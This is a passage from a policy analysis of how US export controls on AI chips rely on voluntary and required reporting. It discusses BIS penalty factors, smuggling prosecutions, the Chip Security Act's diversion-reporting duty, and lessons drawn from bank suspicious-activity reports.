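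If it did, TSMC may still qualify for credit at BIS because it wrote before the news broke. That would depend on whether an agency had already opened an inquiry based on the same information. Prosecutors apply a stricter test, under which a firm must show that it faced no imminent threat of exposure. Extreme Networks failed that condition, and a firm that reports after an outside laboratory has found its product in the wrong machine would struggle to meet it.

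### Why Factor D does not reach deceived suppliers

Suppose instead that TSMC had no reason to suspect its customer and learned the truth from TechInsights. It would then know about someone else's violation without having committed one itself. If it had stopped shipping and told nobody, BIS could not have used Factor D against it.

Factor D covers only a firm's own violations, and OEE has no penalty to increase if the firm hasn't committed one. BIS would need a rule making silence itself an offence to penalise a deceived supplier for not reporting.

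A supplier that keeps selling to the customer or servicing the diverted goods after learning of the diversion commits its own violation, and silence about that violation can count under Factor D. Cadence's transfer to Phytium shows how a company can stop dealing with a forbidden customer and then break the rules again while ending the relationship.

A chipmaker that discovers a diversion can protect itself by cutting off the customer without reporting it. The customer can then look for another supplier, and enforcement agents may never learn of the diversion.

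### Megaspeed and Nvidia

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, began without a supplier coming forward. It started in 2024 after the Commerce Department's own monitoring found suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, which a tip from a supplier could have given them at the start. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June.

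Also that June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the case, which was still open in November 2026. The statement does not accuse Nvidia of anything or address whether Nvidia suspected Megaspeed before the request.

### What chipmakers say they can see

Chipmakers argue that they lose track of their products after the first sale. A chip may pass from the maker to a server company, a distributor and a data centre before anyone turns it on. Grunewald, who supports tougher enforcement, agrees that neither BIS nor exporters can fully see where chips end up or who owns them.

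A company can obey the rules and still find its products in China. A general belief that smuggling occurs does not give it knowledge about any particular server. But an executive who knows that smugglers are active has more reason to ask where the machines are going when there is a warning sign, such as orders that look out of proportion to the customer's business.

Critics reply that firms often know more than they admit, and that the law gives them a reason not to investigate. Grunewald blames the lack of visibility partly on the wilfulness standard for criminal liability and partly on BIS, which is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence that a firm actually knew of a violation. If that is right, BIS is not fully using its own definition of knowledge, which also covers firms that avoid learning the facts.

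The Cadence case supports the critics. The company sold complicated equipment that its own technicians installed, and its sales, support and credit staff held between them the information that would have identified the customer. The TSMC case is more mixed, because the company manufactures chips to its customers' designs but has to rely on them to say who will use the chips. A chipmaker that sells through several intermediaries may know less than either company about who uses its products.

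Distributors could fill some of the gap, though it may be getting harder to obtain information from Chinese ones. Fisher-Owens told Kharon in May that until recently an exporter could require a Chinese distributor to give its customers' full names for screening. Beijing has since told Chinese businesses to ignore certain US sanctions, after Washington targeted independent oil refineries. He expects some distributors to keep cooperating to please their American and European suppliers, but fewer than before.

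### Smugglers and the people who expose them

In February 2026 Peters told Congress about new criminal cases in Texas and Florida, where federal prosecutors accuse people and companies of smuggling AI chips or exporting them without a licence. He did not say how agents had found the cases. According to the joint statement, by November prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration, involving goods worth billions of dollars in total.

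In the largest case, prosecutors in New York charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to send China $2.5 billion of servers made by Super Micro, an American company, through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. One defendant, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, was a co-founder, executive vice president and board member of Super Micro. If the allegations are true, he was helping to run the scheme while sitting on the board that could have ordered a disclosure.

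This complicates the division between established firms and smugglers. Super Micro has customers, lawyers and a reputation to protect, all of which normally make a company more likely to disclose violations. But it can disclose only what honest people inside it discover, and a senior conspirator is well placed to hide violations from them. Lower-level employees who handle orders that make little sense may be the most likely to report a violation.

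The government has said little about how its smuggling investigations began, and none of those with a known origin began with a disclosure by the smuggler. Commerce's monitoring led to the Megaspeed investigation, and an anonymous tip led to the three arrests in Singapore in 2025. Companies such as TechInsights, which takes chips apart commercially, have also exposed possible violations in the course of their business. Hindenburg Research, a short seller that profits when a company's shares fall, alleged that Super Micro had supplied a distributor in Russia despite sanctions.

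Public reports have also documented smuggling without starting from a known enforcement case. Grunewald cites three from 2024 that together covered nearly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $230 million. They drew on interviews with smugglers, procurement records and visits to warehouses. The same year, a Chinese start-up founder estimated that there were more than 100,000 H100s in China, where nobody could lawfully sell them. If that estimate is roughly right, the three reports covered at most a tenth of the total.

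## Reports that the law requires

Making reporting compulsory is the main alternative to the penalty for deliberate silence and the proposed awards for insiders, neither of which would oblige a deceived chipmaker to report a diversion. BIS already requires several kinds of report from companies that make and sell advanced chips, and Congress may soon add a duty to report diversion.

### Duties already in force

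All these reports go to BIS:

| Duty | Who reports | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips just below the restricted threshold, since 2023 | Exporter | The planned sale | Before export |
| Foundry rule, January 2025 | Foundry | Sales to certain chip designers, with details of each designer | Quarterly |
| Licences for China, January 2026 | Exporter | Certifications about the buyer, testing and shipment volumes | With the application, then as the licence requires |
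| Five higher-risk countries, November 2026 | Exporter, re-exporter or transferor | Shipments to US-headquartered users | As a condition of shipping without a licence |
| Recommender systems, November 2026 | Firm relying on the exclusion | Computing used only for these systems | As a condition of operating without a licence |

The oldest of these duties dates from the October 2023 chip rules. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that BIS began requiring notification for some chips that performed just below the restricted level.

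Failing to file a required report violates the EAR, so the usual civil maximum applies, and a wilful failure is a crime. The penalty can be larger when the report is a condition of shipping without a licence. Suppose an American cloud company sends $50 million of servers to its own data centre in Malaysia and forgets to report them. If it loses the exclusion as a result, it has made an unlicensed export and could face a penalty of up to $100 million.

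### Foundries and their customers

Three months after TSMC's dies turned up in a Huawei processor, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued a rule for foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. The rule took effect on 16 January 2025. Foundries and chip packagers must now presume, unless there is proof otherwise, that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip, which needs a licence for many destinations.

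A foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the designer, or if the designer belongs to a class that the rule treats as "authorised". It can also do so if it or an approved packager confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, far fewer than large AI processors have.

The reporting duty concerns the authorised designers, which BIS has not individually approved. Each designer completes a "know your customer" form, and the foundry sends the information to BIS with its quarterly sales report. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) confirms that the rule remained in force when the new administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader licensing scheme issued a day earlier. In November 2026 BIS removed some of the ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate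 parent is based.

A front company can lie on the form, but the lie is itself a violation, and BIS gets a dated record that it can compare with what the same designer told another foundry. These reports may help an analyst spot a suspicious designer, but their weakness is that they describe sales the foundry believes to be lawful.

### Conditions on licences for China

An exporter must give BIS a lot of information before selling chips up to roughly the H200's level to China. Besides meeting the volume limit and customer screening requirements described earlier, it must arrange independent testing in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The licence also restricts the buyer from serving certain remote users, including those located or with an ultimate parent in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries, and companies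 on the Entity List.

A false certification or a breach of a licence condition is a violation. BIS can also add reporting duties to an individual licence. Licences are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many exporters have to report on their chips after delivery.

These conditions bind only companies that apply for a licence, though the seller's records may still help agents if licensed chips later go missing.

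### Data centres with Chinese customers

The November 2026 rule extends these duties to companies that rent out computing power. Exporters, foundries and data centres must check whether their customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The duty to check does not itself require a report to BIS, but it makes it harder for companies to claim they did not know. Factor D discourages companies from looking for violations, and the duty to check may also partly offset that effect.

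Data centres that already provide more than the threshold amount of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November, by 17 February 2027, or face what the rule calls "future export restrictions". EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) notes that the threshold applies to total access across linked data centres, so an operator cannot stay below it by splitting one customer's computing among connected sites.

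To apply, an operator has to tell BIS about its Chinese customer. BIS had treated this kind of business as outside the EAR since 2009, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) warns that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments. If BIS thinks some of them were violations, an application could give it evidence against the applicant. The application would not count as a VSD, which has to go to OEE. A worried operator might file a separate VSD, or reduce the customer's access below the threshold and report nothing. Reducing access would serve the rule's aim of limiting Chinese access, but BIS would not learn what the customer had already done.

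The duty also continues after the sale. If a data centre starts to provide a Chinese company with computing above the threshold in 2028, it will need a licence, even if it bought its chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. The duty therefore falls on the company most likely to know who the tenants are. Enforcing it against an operator with no American business will be difficult, although BIS can threaten to cut off the operator's supply of chips.

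Some foreign governments collect their own reports. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for powerful American AI chips that leave or pass through the country. In November, its trade ministry was checking whether chips imported by a company called Speedmatrix had later left the country lawfully. Records like these could help BIS if Malaysia shares them.

### A precedent in boycott reports

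BIS has long required companies to report some conduct by others. Under the EAR's anti-boycott rules, American firms must report each quarter any request they receive to take part in a foreign boycott that the United States does not support, such as a customer's demand for a certificate that goods contain no Israeli parts. Since 2024, BIS has published a list of those who make such requests. Miller & Chevalier count 80 names added in 2025 and another 33 by June 2026.

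Firms that report boycott requests benefit from the list of requesters because they can screen new customers against it. BIS could also publish the names of distributors that several suppliers had reported for diverting chips. It would need to be more careful with those reports, because an odd delivery address may have an innocent explanation, whereas a boycott request is usually in writing and the document is proof that it was made.

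Companies still make voluntary disclosures in anti-boycott cases, even though the law also requires reports. BIS published four anti-boycott settlements between January 2025 and June 2026, and all four involved a voluntary self-disclosure, according to Miller & Chevalier.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would create the duty that is missing for diverted chips. As introduced in May 2025, it would apply to anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export a covered chip. Such a firm would have to notify the head of BIS promptly if it obtained credible information that:

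- the chip was somewhere other than the location given in the application;
- someone had diverted it to a different user;
- someone had tampered with it or tried to, for example by disabling or deceiving its location check.

BIS would presumably write this duty into the EAR, in which case the ordinary penalties would apply to a firm that stayed silent.

The bill is not yet law. In November, senators were considering it and two other chip bills for the annual defence bill, so it is very probably among the three that Senator Scott cleared on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, reports that this was the first time he had signalled support for the measures. Congressional leaders had not released the final text by 4 December and could still change or drop the duty.

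In the running example, the request from Shenzhen for a spare part is surely credible information. But the server maker had exported the machine to a country for which it needed no licence, so the bill as introduced might not apply. The November rule has narrowed this gap by requiring licences for exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

A reporting duty limited to licence holders would leave a larger gap for chips that smugglers buy inside the United States. A supplier that sells to an American buyer needs no export licence, so it would not have to report what it later learned. In Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, prosecutors alleged that a network used straw purchasers and American warehouses to export, or try to export, at least $160 million of AI chips to China and Hong Kong. Workers replaced the manufacturer's labels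 and described the goods as "adapters". Congress could close the gap by applying the duty to anyone who makes or sells the chips.

### How location checks would produce reports

The bill would also require a way to verify where chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possibilities in the current draft: facility inspections, company attestations, and "pings", in which the chip signals its location.

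An inspector who finds empty racks would give the exporter strong evidence to report. Attestations would produce far less evidence, since a customer that has diverted its chips will sign a form saying that it hasn't. Location pings could produce the most reports and the most false alarms. If an exporter checks 500,000 chips once a month, it makes six million checks a year. If one check in 10,000 wrongly shows a chip in the wrong place, the exporter will have 600 false alarms a year to explain. It could keep most of these from reaching BIS by repeating the check or calling the customer before deciding whether the information is credible.

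The bill requires firms both to find things out and to report what they know, and each duty depends on the other. A firm that only had to report what it knew would have an incentive to know less. Nvidia has monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence, which Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) mentions in its account of the tracking debate. With only the reporting duty, a chipmaker might prefer not to receive location data from its customers.

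The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, replied in an interview with MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had told him otherwise in technical discussions. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

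Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill, so it does not establish how well tracking would work against a smuggler trying to defeat it. The industry's objection mostly does not apply to the reporting duty, because a firm needs no new technology to forward an email about a spare part.

### What bank reports suggest

Banks offer the best evidence of how compulsory reporting about other people works. An American bank that suspects a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime must generally file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN within 30 days of detecting it. The bank must not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from being sued for filing one.

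Banks file these reports about every sort of crime, and FinCEN received about 4.6 million of them in fiscal 2023. To make the relevant ones easier to find, FinCEN and BIS issued a joint alert in June 2022 that described signs of evasion of the export controls on Russia and asked banks to include a keyword in their reports. In November 2023 they added a second keyword for export evasion anywhere else, which would include chips bound for China. In roughly the first year after the first alert, FinCEN counted 333 reports of suspected evasion of the Russia controls, covering nearly $1 billion of transactions.

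By December 2024, BIS had acted on about one in nine of the roughly 1,400 export-evasion reports it had reviewed. If an analyst spent two hours reading each report, a figure assumed here for illustration, BIS spent about 18 hours for each one it acted on. That is little time, although acting on a report could mean only sending a lead to an agent.

Several chip prosecutions show what a bank might notice that nobody else would. Morrison Foerster describe the following allegations:

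- Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry, ordered AI chips while the conspirators received nearly $4 million in wire transfers from China.
- The owners of ALX Solutions, a California company, set it up 20 days after the licence requirement for its chips began. It received about $1 million from a Chinese company that was not listed as receiving any of the goods.
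- One defendant in Operation Gatekeeper, who has pleaded guilty, received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China.

A chipmaker would probably not have seen any of these payments. No public information shows whether a bank's report started any of the three investigations. ALX had failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore, so agents had at least one other reason to look at it.

Banks have large departments for required reporting, examiners who inspect them regularly, and decades of practice, all of which chip companies lack. But banks know much less about chips. A bank sees that a property company has received money from China, while a server maker knows the machine's serial number and where someone asked for it to be repaired.

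### Comparing required and voluntary reports

The clearest advantage of a duty to report is that it would cover suppliers that have been deceived. Such a supplier has broken no rule, so a reduced penalty gives it no reason to report, and it does not want to lose a customer. The duty would do little about an owner who is part of the scheme, because anyone willing to smuggle chips will also be willing to break a reporting rule.

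Voluntary reports are likely to be better on average, because a firm seeking VSD credit has a reason to investigate for months and send a full account, while a firm that is required to report may send only the minimum. A required report could still be very useful if it arrived quickly and included the serial number, the original buyer and the new address, which would be enough for agents to start investigating.

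Fear of punishment can also produce too many reports. Suppose a report costs a firm $2,000 to prepare, and BIS has a 5% chance of discovering a real diversion that the firm failed to report. If the penalty is $374,000, reporting is cheaper whenever the firm thinks its suspicion has more than about an 11% chance of being right. If BIS could base the fine on a $100 million sale, the penalty could be $200 million, and reporting would be cheaper for any suspicion with more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of being right. A very large penalty for silence would therefore bring BIS many reports that the senders did not believe. Banks face a similar incentive, since regulators punish them far more readily for failing to report than for reporting unnecessarily.

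The cost to firms would depend mainly on whether they had to search for diversion or only report what they came across. Passing on a suspicious email costs little, but monitoring half a million chips could cost a great deal. A legal duty to report makes a firm less likely to lose the customer than a voluntary tip does, because a distributor gains less by switching to another server maker if they all have the same duty. Confidentiality and protection from lawsuits, which banks already have, would reduce the risk further.

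Because BIS has a small staff, the wording of the duty matters as much as the number of firms it covers. "Credible information" is a stricter standard than suspicion, and BIS could improve the quality of reports by giving examples of what meets it, as it did for minor violations. A standard form with serial numbers would let analysts match reports about the same distributor without reading each one closely. Otherwise BIS, which already has too few agents to follow up leads, would also need more people to read the reports.

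BIS would also have to decide whether a firm required to report a diversion could still get credit for voluntarily disclosing its own part in it. Suppose the server maker finds that its own sales manager knew about the resale to Shenzhen. The required report about the machines would lead agents to the maker's own violation. If BIS then refused to treat the maker's disclosure as voluntary, the maker would lose the halved base penalty and have a strong reason to report neither the diversion nor its violation. BIS could avoid this by giving full VSD credit to a firm that reports the diversion on time and then fully discloses its own role.
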